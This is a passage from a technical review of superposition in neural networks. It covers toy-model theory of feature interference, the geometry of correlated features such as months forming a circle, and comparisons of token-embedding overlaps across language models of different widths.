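Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the loss falls slowly as the model widens. Above it, all the loss comes from interference. The variance of this interference is proportional to 1/m as long as the width m is much smaller than the number of features n, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. The trained models showed both patterns.

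The approximation predicts a slightly higher loss in full representation than the trained models reach. To find the source of the gap, Guo and colleagues forced all vectors to have equal length, which hardly changed the loss. The average squared overlap in these models was at its lower limit, but the interference wasn't quite Gaussian. Large positive values were rarer than in a Gaussian distribution, which lowers the loss because the ReLU blocks only negative interference. The difference shrank as the number of features per dimension grew. In another variant, they froze the directions at their random starting values and trained only a common length and a common bias. The loss changed with width in much the same way, so the benefit of extra width doesn't depend on finding a special arrangement of the vectors.

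Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a related result for fixed directions. In their model, features are either on or off, and the ReLU readout must be nonzero for exactly the features that are on. If the directions are close to a tight frame and have small overlaps, the readout succeeds with high probability on random sets of at most a constant times m/log n active features. For E active features, this guarantee requires a width of order E log n, close to the critical width of Guo and colleagues. The theorems guarantee success on every possible set of active features only for much smaller sets, of up to about √m features for equiangular tight frames. A wide model can therefore represent all its features well on typical inputs and still fail on rare combinations.

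### Capacity and local structure

Ivanov and colleagues asked how completely toy models use their dimensions. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, covering 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity, with two runs for each combination. Throughout, the feature dimensionalities added up to nearly the model's width, m, so the models used almost all their dimensions.

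Their spectral theory connects this total to the arrangement of the features through the matrix WWᵀ. An eigenspace of this matrix is a set of directions that it stretches by the same factor λ, which measures how crowded those directions are. Each feature vector's squared length is split among the eigenspaces. Its feature dimensionality is its squared length divided by the average of λ weighted by these shares. Ivanov and colleagues call a feature localized if it lies in a single eigenspace, and they proved that every feature is localized if the feature dimensionalities add up to exactly m. This is a spectral version of the theorem of Scherlis and colleagues about perpendicular blocks. It is consistent with both the small polytopes of Elhage and colleagues and the spread-out arrangement of Cowsik and colleagues, because one block can fill the whole space.

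A total feature dimensionality close to m is also weaker evidence of localization than it may seem. A feature's dimensionality cannot exceed its leverage, wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ, and the leverages add up to m in any model that uses all m dimensions. Suppose a unit vector has half its squared length in an eigenspace with λ = 3/2, the value for a triangle, and half in one with λ = 2, the value for an antipodal pair. Its feature dimensionality is 1/1.75, or 0.571, and its leverage is 0.583. The vector is as far from localized as these two eigenspaces allow, but its feature dimensionality is only 2% below its leverage.

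Ivanov and colleagues also measured localization directly. Features were more localized on dense inputs, where interference is stronger, and more diffuse on sparse ones. So at a given sparsity, some features in these larger models can extend across several eigenspaces even though the model as a whole wastes very little room. Even the sparsest runs had about 10 active features per input, so the sweep doesn't cover the very sparse inputs for which the theory of small polytopes works best.

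### Common and rare features

When features differ in frequency, added width tends to benefit the more common ones first. Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε), where a larger ε means a steeper decline. When the model represented only some of the features, the more frequent ones were more likely to have vectors, and rarer ones gained them as the width grew. The critical width rose with ε, because dropping a very rare feature adds little loss, so representing it reduces the total loss only once interference is low.

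At a given width, the loss fell as ε increased, because the models gave frequent features more room. Guo and colleagues measured this room by rescaling all the vectors to length one and computing each feature's leverage. Features with higher leverage overlapped less with the rest and received less interference. Features split clearly into represented and dropped ones up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, vector lengths instead declined smoothly from common to rare features.

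In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) instead used weight decay to control the number of represented features. They used both ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, and a negative setting, which pulls every feature vector towards length one. Many of their runs had 1,000 features, widths from 10 to 100 and an average of one active feature per input. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

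Strong weight decay led to weak superposition, in which the model represented about m features. Negative weight decay led to strong superposition, in which the model represented nearly all the features. Weight decay had these effects across many frequency distributions. Weak superposition differs from the partial representation in Guo and colleagues' models, which used no weight decay and could represent many more than m features while dropping others.

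In weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so it depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss in the ideal case falls with width m as m^(−(α − 1)). At α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 29%. In strong superposition, the loss came mainly from squared overlaps between features, so it fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

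In the strongly superposed models, the most frequent features had vectors longer than 1 and were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average squared overlap close to the lower limit. Rarer features had vectors shorter than 1 and larger overlaps. In a model of width m, the nearly perpendicular group contained about m²/2 features, up to the total number of features. For 1,000 features, this gives 200 at a width of 20 and 800 at a width of 40. Widening a model can therefore move many existing features into the nearly perpendicular group.

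For steeper distributions, the crowded features dominate the loss. Liu and colleagues found that the loss exponent was about 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever is larger, so the 1/m rule held up to an α of about 1.5. They can explain the two extremes but did not derive the formula for the exponent.

In the fully represented models of Guo and colleagues, more frequent features had slightly shorter vectors, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. The two sets of runs differ in weight decay, among other things, so vector length alone doesn't reliably indicate how common a feature is. Both groups found that frequent features have smaller overlaps.

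### When width repeats the geometry

Elhage and colleagues concluded that doubling the width just doubles the number of features, as long as there are many more features than dimensions. The larger models support this only in part. For equally important and equally rare features, doubling the width has the following effects:

| Arrangement | Represented features | Typical overlap | Feature dimensionality |
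|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate polytopes, with features still to add | Double | Same angles within each shape | Same |
| Spread-out, partial representation | Roughly double | Falls by a factor of about 1.4 | Roughly the same |
| Spread-out, full representation | No change | Falls by a factor of about 1.4 | Doubles |

The claim holds best for small polytopes. In a spread-out partial representation, the simplified formula for r also implies that the number of features is proportional to the width. As width grows, the total interference on each feature then stays the same, but it comes from more features with smaller overlaps. Guo and colleagues found that features per dimension peak near the critical width, so the proportionality is only approximate. Above that width the claim fails, because no features are left to add.

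Small polytopes also work poorly when many features share each dimension. Antipodal pairs hold two features per dimension and square antiprisms about 2.7, while the model with 10,000 features and a width of 350 holds almost 29. Dividing those features among separate planes would put 57 in each, only 6.3° apart, and an active feature would produce almost its full signal in its neighbours' readouts. If the features instead spread over all 350 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps add up to the same total, but the typical overlap is only about 0.05. A negative bias can cancel an overlap of that size when few features are active.

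The change from polytopes to a spread-out arrangement seems to be gradual, since the largest overlaps lost their dominance as the models of Cowsik and colleagues grew. Many dimensions and many features per dimension favour the spread-out arrangement. Many active features probably do too, but they aren't always necessary. Liu and colleagues found the arrangement in runs that averaged only one active feature, although their negative weight decay forced the models to represent features they might otherwise have dropped.

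### What a narrow model lacks

Below the critical width, a narrow model doesn't represent some features at all, so no method can match them to their counterparts in a wider model. The missing features are mostly the rarest ones when frequencies differ, and the least important are dropped first when importance differs, as in the smaller models of Elhage et al. and Scherlis et al. If all features are equally common and important, nothing in the data determines which ones are dropped. Two narrow models that each represent an independently chosen half of the features would share only half of those they represent.

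The missing features can be numerous but account for little of the activity. If 10,000 features have frequencies proportional to 1/i, the rarest 5,000 account for only about 7% of all activations. If a wide model represented all 10,000 and a narrow model lacked exactly those 5,000, only half of the wide model's features would have counterparts in the narrow model, but that half would account for about 93% of the activations. The match rate across widths therefore depends heavily on whether we weight features equally or by how often they are active.

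## Toy models with correlated features

Features in real text are correlated. "January" appears near "February" or "December" more often than near "August". Most toy models leave out these correlations. The noise approximation of Guo and colleagues, for example, assumes all features switch on independently.

When comparing widths, the assumption that features are independent probably matters more than the assumption that they are equally important or frequent. Importance and frequency mostly affect how much space a feature gets, while correlations affect which features share that space. If features are independent and identical, their grouping is arbitrary. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues showed that correlations strongly influence how features are grouped in neurons. They noted that if the grouping were random, researchers could detect neurons that respond to several unrelated features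 by comparing models.

### Orthogonal, side by side or merged

Elhage and colleagues made features correlated by using one random draw to decide whether a whole set of features was active. The values of the active features were still independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

With two correlated pairs and a width of 2, the models put the two features of each pair at right angles. With two anticorrelated pairs, they put them in opposite directions. Both results follow from the fact that an antipodal pair adds to the loss only when both features are active. For independent features of equal importance, this loss is p²/3. If the features always occur together, it rises to p/3, which is more than the loss from dropping one of them. If they never occur together, it is zero, however common they are.

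Three correlated pairs of features in a plane formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side. Neighbours then interfere positively, but this mostly affects features that are active anyway. According to Elhage and colleagues, correlated features are orthogonal if possible, otherwise close together, and they merge if there is too little room.

When two features, a and b, always occur together and have to share one dimension, the model can merge them by storing (a + b)/√2, their first principal component (the combination that varies most). It then outputs the average of a and b for both features, so it cannot recover the difference between them. The loss is p/12, a quarter of the loss of an antipodal pair. In the experiment with three pairs, no pair merged when p was below about 0.05. One pair merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25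 and 0.5.

A merged pair is a problem for feature matching. If a wider model has separate directions for a and b, the narrow model has only one direction to match with both.

Overlap between feature directions can also be a poor guide to which features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained a model of width 10 on two sets of ten correlated features. Within each set, the directions were nearly orthogonal, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets.

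### Constructive interference

Prieto and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which related features overlap strongly and the overlap helps the model. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value x, and the model represents both along one dimension with vectors of length 1/√2. The readout of the first feature is then exactly x, with x/2 coming from the feature itself and x/2 from the second feature's interference.

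The same thing happens on a larger scale in a linear autoencoder, which is the toy model without its ReLU. Its best WᵀW is a projection P onto the top m principal components of the data. If the data vary in only m directions, this projection leaves every input unchanged. With each feature measured from its average, this means

xᵢ = Pᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼxⱼ

The interference on feature i is therefore (1 − Pᵢᵢ)xᵢ, which is exactly the part of the signal that its short vector doesn't supply. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They say a feature is in linear superposition if it overlaps with others but a linear readout can still recover it accurately, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout can.

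Shi and colleagues show that if n independent features have equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions loses at least the combined variance of n − m features. For 12 features in two dimensions, the loss is at least 10/12 of the total variance. If the 12 features are correlated so that they vary in only two directions, the loss can be zero.

Constructive interference also needs much smaller weights than filtering out interference with a ReLU. With constructive interference, the squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to the trace of the projection P, which equals the width m. With ReLU filtering, every represented feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about n for n features. For 10,000 features and a width of 200, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalizes this total, so it pushes a model towards the projection. This argument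 works only if the data lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, since otherwise the projection reconstructs them badly. The correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues don't meet this condition because the values within a pair are independent.

The small weights affect how researchers should count represented features. In this example, the average squared length is 0.02, which corresponds to a length of about 0.14. Liu, Liu and Gore counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. By that rule, a typical feature here would count as dropped, even if the model can reconstruct it well from the other words in the passage.

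The two mechanisms can also work together. Real data are only approximately low-dimensional, so a projection produces some false signals. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them.

### Twelve features in a cycle

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 on-or-off features, one for each month, to see when a ReLU model uses each mechanism. Each sample starts from a random point in the year, and each month is active with a probability that falls with its distance from that point. At the default settings, the probability is about 95% for the month at that point and 0.1% for the month on the opposite side of the year.

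The linear autoencoder projected the features onto the top principal components, as theory predicts. The ReLU autoencoder did much the same at widths below 6 and arranged the months in a circle. At widths from 6 to 10 it formed antipodal pairs, and at width 12 it gave every month its own orthogonal direction. In their ideal forms, these arrangements have the following cosines:

| Width | Arrangement | Cosine with the next month | Cosine with the opposite month |
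|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Circle | 0.87 | −1 |
| 6 | Antipodal pairs | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | Orthogonal | 0 | 0 |

The change at width 6 makes sense because six dimensions are the fewest that can hold 12 features as antipodal pairs. Each pair consists of two months that rarely occur together, so the ReLU readout makes few errors.

Added width changes the kind of arrangement here, whereas in the large models with independent features it gradually shrinks typical overlaps. With the same data, January and February are close neighbours at width 2 and orthogonal at width 6. A method that identified January by its overlap with February would therefore work between two models of width 2 but not between models of widths 2 and 6.

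Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with features arranged along a figure of eight and over a sphere. The linear and ReLU models again had similar Gram matrices at widths 2 and 3, then diverged at larger widths.

### Ten thousand words

The main experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses correlations from real text while keeping the true features known. The features are the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop words such as "the". Each sample records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, but not their order or how often they occur. Prieto and colleagues trained the usual ReLU toy model on 1.6 million of these samples, a set-up they call Bag-of-Words Superposition.

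At width 200, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the norm argument. They judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the vectors, which can distort distances. Three mapping methods gave similar pictures, but the overlaps themselves would be a better basis for comparing widths.

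A model can cluster words by meaning even when it represents them inaccurately. Words for which the model explained less than 30% of the variance still formed such clusters. At width 200, the science words formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the model reconstructed many of them only partly. A narrow model can therefore place a word near the right neighbours before it has enough room to distinguish the word from them. Matching words by position might then find the right region of a wider model but choose the wrong word within it.

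The word "Beatles" shows how constructive interference and filtering combine. The model explained more than half of the word's variance on held-out text, but it could barely reconstruct the word when no other word was active. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

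At width 800, with a threshold of half the variance explained, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 rarer words were in non-linear superposition. This is limited evidence for constructive interference, because a feature with an almost dedicated dimension also counts as linear superposition if it overlaps at all with other features. A model of width 800 has enough dimensions to give 522 words nearly orthogonal directions.

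Prieto and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the 12 month vectors at width 1,000, and the months formed a circle. No two of the vectors were orthogonal, and a linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance. A model needs about 12 dimensions to recover 12 words that vary separately, so the circle is probably only the largest pattern in the vectors. A plot with a third component shows the circle bending up and down.

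Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the model widened, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency, since months are more common and get more room. Two models of different widths can therefore have similar arrangements for some groups of features but not others.

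### Why months form a circle

The circle follows from the correlations between months. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, each row of the 12 × 12 correlation matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors are waves around the year. If the correlation also falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves, a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, have the largest eigenvalues. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, and faster waves add the bends.

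Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a result of this kind for word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. The embeddings approximate a matrix M whose entries are roughly

log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) )

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear close together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. An embedding of width m keeps the m largest eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

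In both a word embedding and a linear autoencoder, each new dimension adds another eigenvector to the Gram matrix. The autoencoder weights all the eigenvectors equally, so once it has as many dimensions as features, its Gram matrix is the identity and the circle disappears. The word embedding weights them by their eigenvalues, so the slow waves dominate at any width and the circle remains. This difference comes from the training objectives, since an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each word separately, while a word embedding is trained to reproduce how words occur together.

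The pattern is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted all information about which months appear near each other from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 Wikipedia words. Embeddings of width 1,000 still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the plot omits "May"). Other seasonal words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Because so many words vary with the season, the months' positions don't depend on a few overlaps that could easily differ between models.

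### The same arrangement in different models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how far shared correlations make separately trained models agree. Each model had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its input, after compressing the input to fewer dimensions than there were classes. For each setting, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. They listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each model and calculated the correlation between the lists for all 45 pairs of models:

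| Correlations in the data | 6 classes, width 2 | 30 classes, width 10 | 90 classes, width 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Around a cycle of all classes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Correlations within pairs made the paired classes orthogonal but left the other angles unconstrained. When the correlations formed a cycle, almost the whole arrangement was the same across seeds. Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, with correlations between seeds of 0.80 to 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have directions that were closer together.

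All these comparisons are between models of the same width. The 12-month example illustrates what could happen across widths. The same measure gives about 0.43 between the ideal circle at width 2 and the ideal antipodal pairs at width 6, which is well below the agreement between seeds for cyclic data but above the level for uncorrelated data. Shared data can therefore make models of the same width agree closely without guaranteeing the same agreement across widths.

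### From bags of words to transformers

In a bag-of-words model, researchers decide in advance that every word is a feature, and the network only has to store the words and read them out. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to work out features from the order and context of words, and its later layers compute with those features. A bag-of-words model has one feature for "May", whether the word is a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

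Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer of width 768 and found that it clustered words by meaning and arranged the months in a circle. But its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task. They trained it at only one width, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arrangement changes as a transformer gets wider.

Circles can also appear without any correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still learned a circle, because it added the numbers using sines and cosines of angles. Another network learned a map of US cities from questions about which city lies north or west of another. When the researchers removed everything from its city vectors except the coordinates, it still answered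 93% of the questions correctly, down from 98%. A wider network that computes in the same way may keep such a shape because the computation uses it, even with enough room to give every number or city its own orthogonal direction.

It is also unclear which of the autoencoder's widths best matches a real language model. With 10,000 words, the autoencoder has 50 features per dimension at width 200 and 12.5 at width 800. A language model with millions of features and a few thousand dimensions would have hundreds per dimension, which suggests the narrow autoencoder, with its strong clusters, is the closer match. But the months became orthogonal while the Roman numerals were still in order, so a language model's most common features might have nearly orthogonal directions while rarer ones still form clusters.

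## Token vectors in language models of different widths

A language model's vocabulary is a ready-made list of features. Each token has a vector whose dimension is the model width, and models in the same family usually share a vocabulary. When they do, row 4,000 of the matrix of token vectors stands for the same token in the smallest and the largest model. Researchers can then compare the two models' Gram matrices, which contain the dot products between token vectors, entry by entry, without needing a sparse autoencoder to find the features.

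A model uses token vectors in two places. The embedding matrix turns each input token into the activation that enters the first layer. The unembedding matrix, also called the language model head, holds one vector per token. The tokens whose vectors have the largest inner products with the final activation get the highest probabilities. Tied models use the same matrix for both, while untied models learn two separate matrices.

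### Overlaps in the output layer

Liu and colleagues measured the heads of four open model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. They rescaled every token vector to length one, computed the cosines between all pairs and averaged their squares. This average fell roughly as 1/m, but the researchers did not fit a line because the data were so noisy.

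Much of this result follows from geometry. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.00128 at width 768 (the smallest GPT-2) and 0.00061 at width 1,600 (the largest). Random directions would give 0.00130 and 0.00063. A 1/m trend, where m is the width, therefore shows only that trained heads stay fairly close to the minimum, as random directions do.

Liu and colleagues also linked the overlaps to the models' loss. They argued that when overlaps are small, the main part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to the average squared overlap. They tested this by fitting

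L = C/m^α + L₀

to losses on four text datasets. All models shared C and α, while each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset had its own L₀, which covers the unpredictability of language. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponent does not isolate the effect of width, because wider models in these families also have more layers. The number of parameters is proportional to the depth times m² and grows roughly as m^2.5, so a model twice as wide has about 40% more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute their own loss and suggest that this loss shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not show what causes the loss in the rest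 of the network.

### Newer models

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured a quantity ε for the input embeddings of dozens of open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. ε is the average cosine between token vectors plus two standard deviations. For random directions in m dimensions, it would be about 2/√m.

| Model | Width | ε | ε for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
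| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 0.416 | 0.079 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.202 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5,120 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

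The models split into a group with ε above 0.2 and a group with ε below 0.1. Wider models are mostly in the low group, but width alone doesn't explain the split. At a width of 2,048, ε is 0.065 for one Qwen 3 model and 0.282 for Llama 3.2 1B. Nearly all models in the high group are tied, but so are a few in the low group, such as the larger Gemmas.

Guha found that ε tends to fall with width in the low group, but few of these models are wider than 6,000. The trend is weak in the Llama 3.1 models. From the 8B to the 405B model, the width quadruples and the value for random directions halves, but ε falls by only about 13%.

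Guha's numbers also show that a small model can be far from the 1/m rule. The average squared overlap equals the square of the average cosine plus the variance of the cosines, so it must be at least ε²/5. Qwen2.5 0.5B, one of the models Liu and colleagues measured, uses the same embeddings for input and output. It has a width of 896 and an ε of 0.36, so its average squared overlap is at least 0.026, or 23 times 1/m.

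Guha uses ε to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions a model could hold, and gets about 40 million for Llama 2 7B. Guha argues that training must pack vectors much better than chance, because random directions would give only 277 at this model's ε of 0.0645, far fewer than its 32,000 tokens. But the 277 figure requires every overlap to be below ε, and some of the model's token pairs exceed it. Random directions at this width have an ε of only 0.031, so by Guha's measure the model's token vectors overlap more than random ones. The capacity estimates are also very sensitive to ε. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate almost a millionfold.

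### The same tokens in different sizes

Two models can have the same average overlap even if different tokens overlap in each. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same tokens overlap across the models within each of three families: GPT-2 (four sizes), Llama 3 (1B to 70B) and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B). They took the same 20,000 random tokens in each model of a family and computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors. They then calculated the correlation between two models' lists of about 200 million cosines.

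Most pairs of models within a family had high correlations, despite their different widths. Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions had correlations near 1, so fine-tuning barely changed the arrangement. But there were two exceptions:

- In Llama 3, the 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B models are untied. Their output vectors correlated strongly with those of the other sizes, but their input vectors did not.
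- The three Gemma 2 models had low correlations with one another.

Lee and colleagues leave both exceptions unexplained. Guha's measurements may explain the Llama result. Untied input embeddings have cosines that closely resemble those of their random starting values, and the random part would differ between models. Tied embeddings look more like output vectors, so comparing the input vectors of a tied and an untied Llama model also compares two different kinds of matrix.

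The Gemma result is harder to explain. Guha found an ε of 0.35 for the 2B model, 0.40 for the 9B and 0.09 for the 27B, so their overlaps differ greatly in size. But shifting or scaling all the cosines in one model by the same amount does not change a correlation, so the pattern of overlaps must differ too.

Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning a larger one, so the high correlations between Llama models may come partly from an arrangement they inherited. The GPT-2 comparison avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues used released models and had no second training run of the same size, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement comes from width rather than the random seed.

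### Smaller overlaps with the same pattern

Suppose three pairs of tokens have cosines of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in a narrow model and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in a wider one. The average squared cosine is four times smaller in the wider model, but the correlation between the two lists is exactly 1. This is basically why the findings of Liu and colleagues are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues.

When a language model widens but still has fewer dimensions than tokens, the overlaps between its token vectors cannot all shrink by the same factor. If every off-diagonal entry of the vectors' Gram matrix were halved while the diagonal stayed at 1, the matrix would have full rank, and the model would need as many dimensions as tokens.

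A calculation shows how much can survive. Suppose that the token vectors have length one and form a tight frame in both models, so the average squared overlap is as low as possible. For n tokens and width m, the Gram matrix is then n/m times a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space that has one axis per token. The correlation between the two models' cosines is highest when the narrow model's subspace lies inside the wide model's. If there are many more tokens than dimensions, it is then about

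√(m₁/m₂)

where m₁ is the smaller width and m₂ the larger. For a doubling of the width this is 0.71, and for the smallest and largest GPT-2 it is 0.69. If the subspaces are unrelated, the correlation is about zero. The linear autoencoders with correlated features have nested subspaces of this kind.

In the nested case, overlaps fall as 1/m, and tokens can still be matched across the two models by their overlaps. A token's list of cosines with other tokens in the narrow model correlates best with the same token's list in the wide model. Its correlation with any other token's list is that best value multiplied by the cosine between the two tokens in the narrow model. If the correspondence between the other tokens is known, only tokens with nearly identical vectors are hard to tell apart.

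A correlation above √(m₁/m₂) would mean that at least one model's overlaps are not at their minimum. This is plausible for tied models, whose overlaps can be far above 1/m. In real models, probably most pairs are nearly perpendicular and a few pairs of related tokens overlap strongly at any width.

*LLaCO* (2026) supports this picture at a width of 4,096. The paper describes a language model that generates text by removing noise from token vectors. The researchers measured how much noise they could add to a token's vector before other tokens matched it better. A formula that treats all token vectors as perpendicular predicted, to within 2%, the noise level at which half of this ranking was lost. The formula's errors at lower noise levels came from a few tokens with similar meanings.

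### Neighbours and intrinsic dimension

Related tokens have little influence on a correlation over all pairs. If each of 20,000 tokens has ten close neighbours in the sample, these make up at most 0.1% of the pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared the neighbourhoods directly. They approximated each token vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1:

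eᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ eⱼ

Rotating, shifting or rescaling all the vectors together doesn't change the weights, so the weights can be compared across widths. Most tokens had very similar weights in different models of the same family, even in Gemma 2 and the Llama 3 input embeddings, the two cases with low overall correlations. A token can therefore have much the same neighbours in two models even if most other cosines differ.

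Some tokens had no similarity between models. Lee and colleagues suspect these tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data and kept their random starting vectors.

Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, had earlier counted shared neighbours in multilingual models, using 45,000 tokens. On average, the XL and XXL sizes of XLM-RoBERTa shared 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours. Different sizes of mT5, another model family, shared 20 to 30. Unrelated embeddings would share about 0.2 by chance, so the mT5 models agree far more than chance predicts, but most of a token's neighbours still differ from one mT5 size to another.

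They also computed the smallest angle between the subspaces that two embedding matrices span. Its cosine was 0.99 for XLM-RoBERTa models and 0.95 to 0.97 for mT5, compared with at most 0.27 for a random matrix. This is weaker evidence than the neighbour counts, because one pattern shared by both models, such as token frequency, could produce such a small angle.

Lee and colleagues' other local measure was intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions a cloud of points actually fills. For each token, they took its 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of their variance. In GPT-2 medium, whose width is 1,024, the count was, for example, 508 for "56", 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit". Tokens with lower values tended to have neighbours with related meanings. For 500 random tokens, the values correlated well between models of different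 sizes within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but poorly within Gemma 2.

These values are less useful as absolute dimensions, because random points from a Gaussian cloud scored 611 on the same measure. Most of the gap between 1,024 and the values for real tokens therefore comes from the method, although Lee and colleagues interpret the values as evidence that token vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

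*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) found surprisingly low intrinsic dimensions in models from Word2Vec to Pythia. However, a group of unusually short token vectors can distort such estimates, according to *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026).

### Trading width for depth

Models of different widths can also differ in how much their responses to different inputs overlap. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in small transformers that read text as bytes. They trained 152 combinations of width and depth across 12 budgets from 0.3 to 50 million parameters.

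The paper's measure F summarizes a matrix with an entry for each pair of input coordinates, such as two different byte values at one position. Each entry measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two coordinates, averaged over texts. F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The sum includes the diagonal, so a high F can mean strong responses, overlapping responses or both. The models are comparable because the input coordinates are the same at every width.

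A 30-million-parameter model with one layer and a width of 1,600 had an F of about 7,300. The model with the lowest validation loss at this parameter budget had 32 layers, a width of 268 and an F of about 70. At every budget from 10 million parameters up, models with a lower F tended to have a lower test loss, with correlations of at least 0.95 between the two. The pattern didn't hold for very small models. At 1 million parameters, the widest model had the lowest F and one of the highest losses.

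At a fixed budget, wider models have fewer layers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of width. Comparing models of equal depth across budgets comes closer, although the wider models also trained on 39 times as much data. Among the models with four layers, F fell from about 15,000 at width 72 to about 590 at width 812. With one layer, it hardly changed, from about 7,800 at width 128 to 7,300 at width 1,600. The results suggest that the effect of extra width on response overlap depends on depth, but isolating that effect would require training models that differ only in width.

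### From tokens to abstract features

Tokens are convenient for these measurements, but unlike the abstract features of middle layers, they come from a fixed vocabulary that a wider model cannot add to. Token measurements therefore resemble full representation in the toy models of Guo and colleagues, and they can't show whether a narrow model has dropped features that a wide one represents.

A token also has a vector even if the model has learned nothing about it. Liu and colleagues took the nonzero lengths of all output vectors as evidence of strong superposition. But Lee and colleagues suspect that some tokens keep their random starting vectors. If so, a nonzero length doesn't prove that the model represents the token well.

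Token embeddings also differ from middle-layer features in how they interfere. Only one token is present at each input position, so token embeddings do not have to share an activation there, whereas many features can be active at once in a middle layer.

Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular in untied models, which store the two in separate matrices. The model uses the input vector to represent a token it has read and the output vector to score that token as a possible next one. Neither matrix has a row for a feature such as "this text is in French".

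*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the intrinsic dimension of hidden activations in six models from three families peaked at about 19 to 22, even as the width doubled or tripled. One of the two estimation methods gave inflated values for the token embeddings at the input layer, but the estimates from the first layer onwards did not have this problem.

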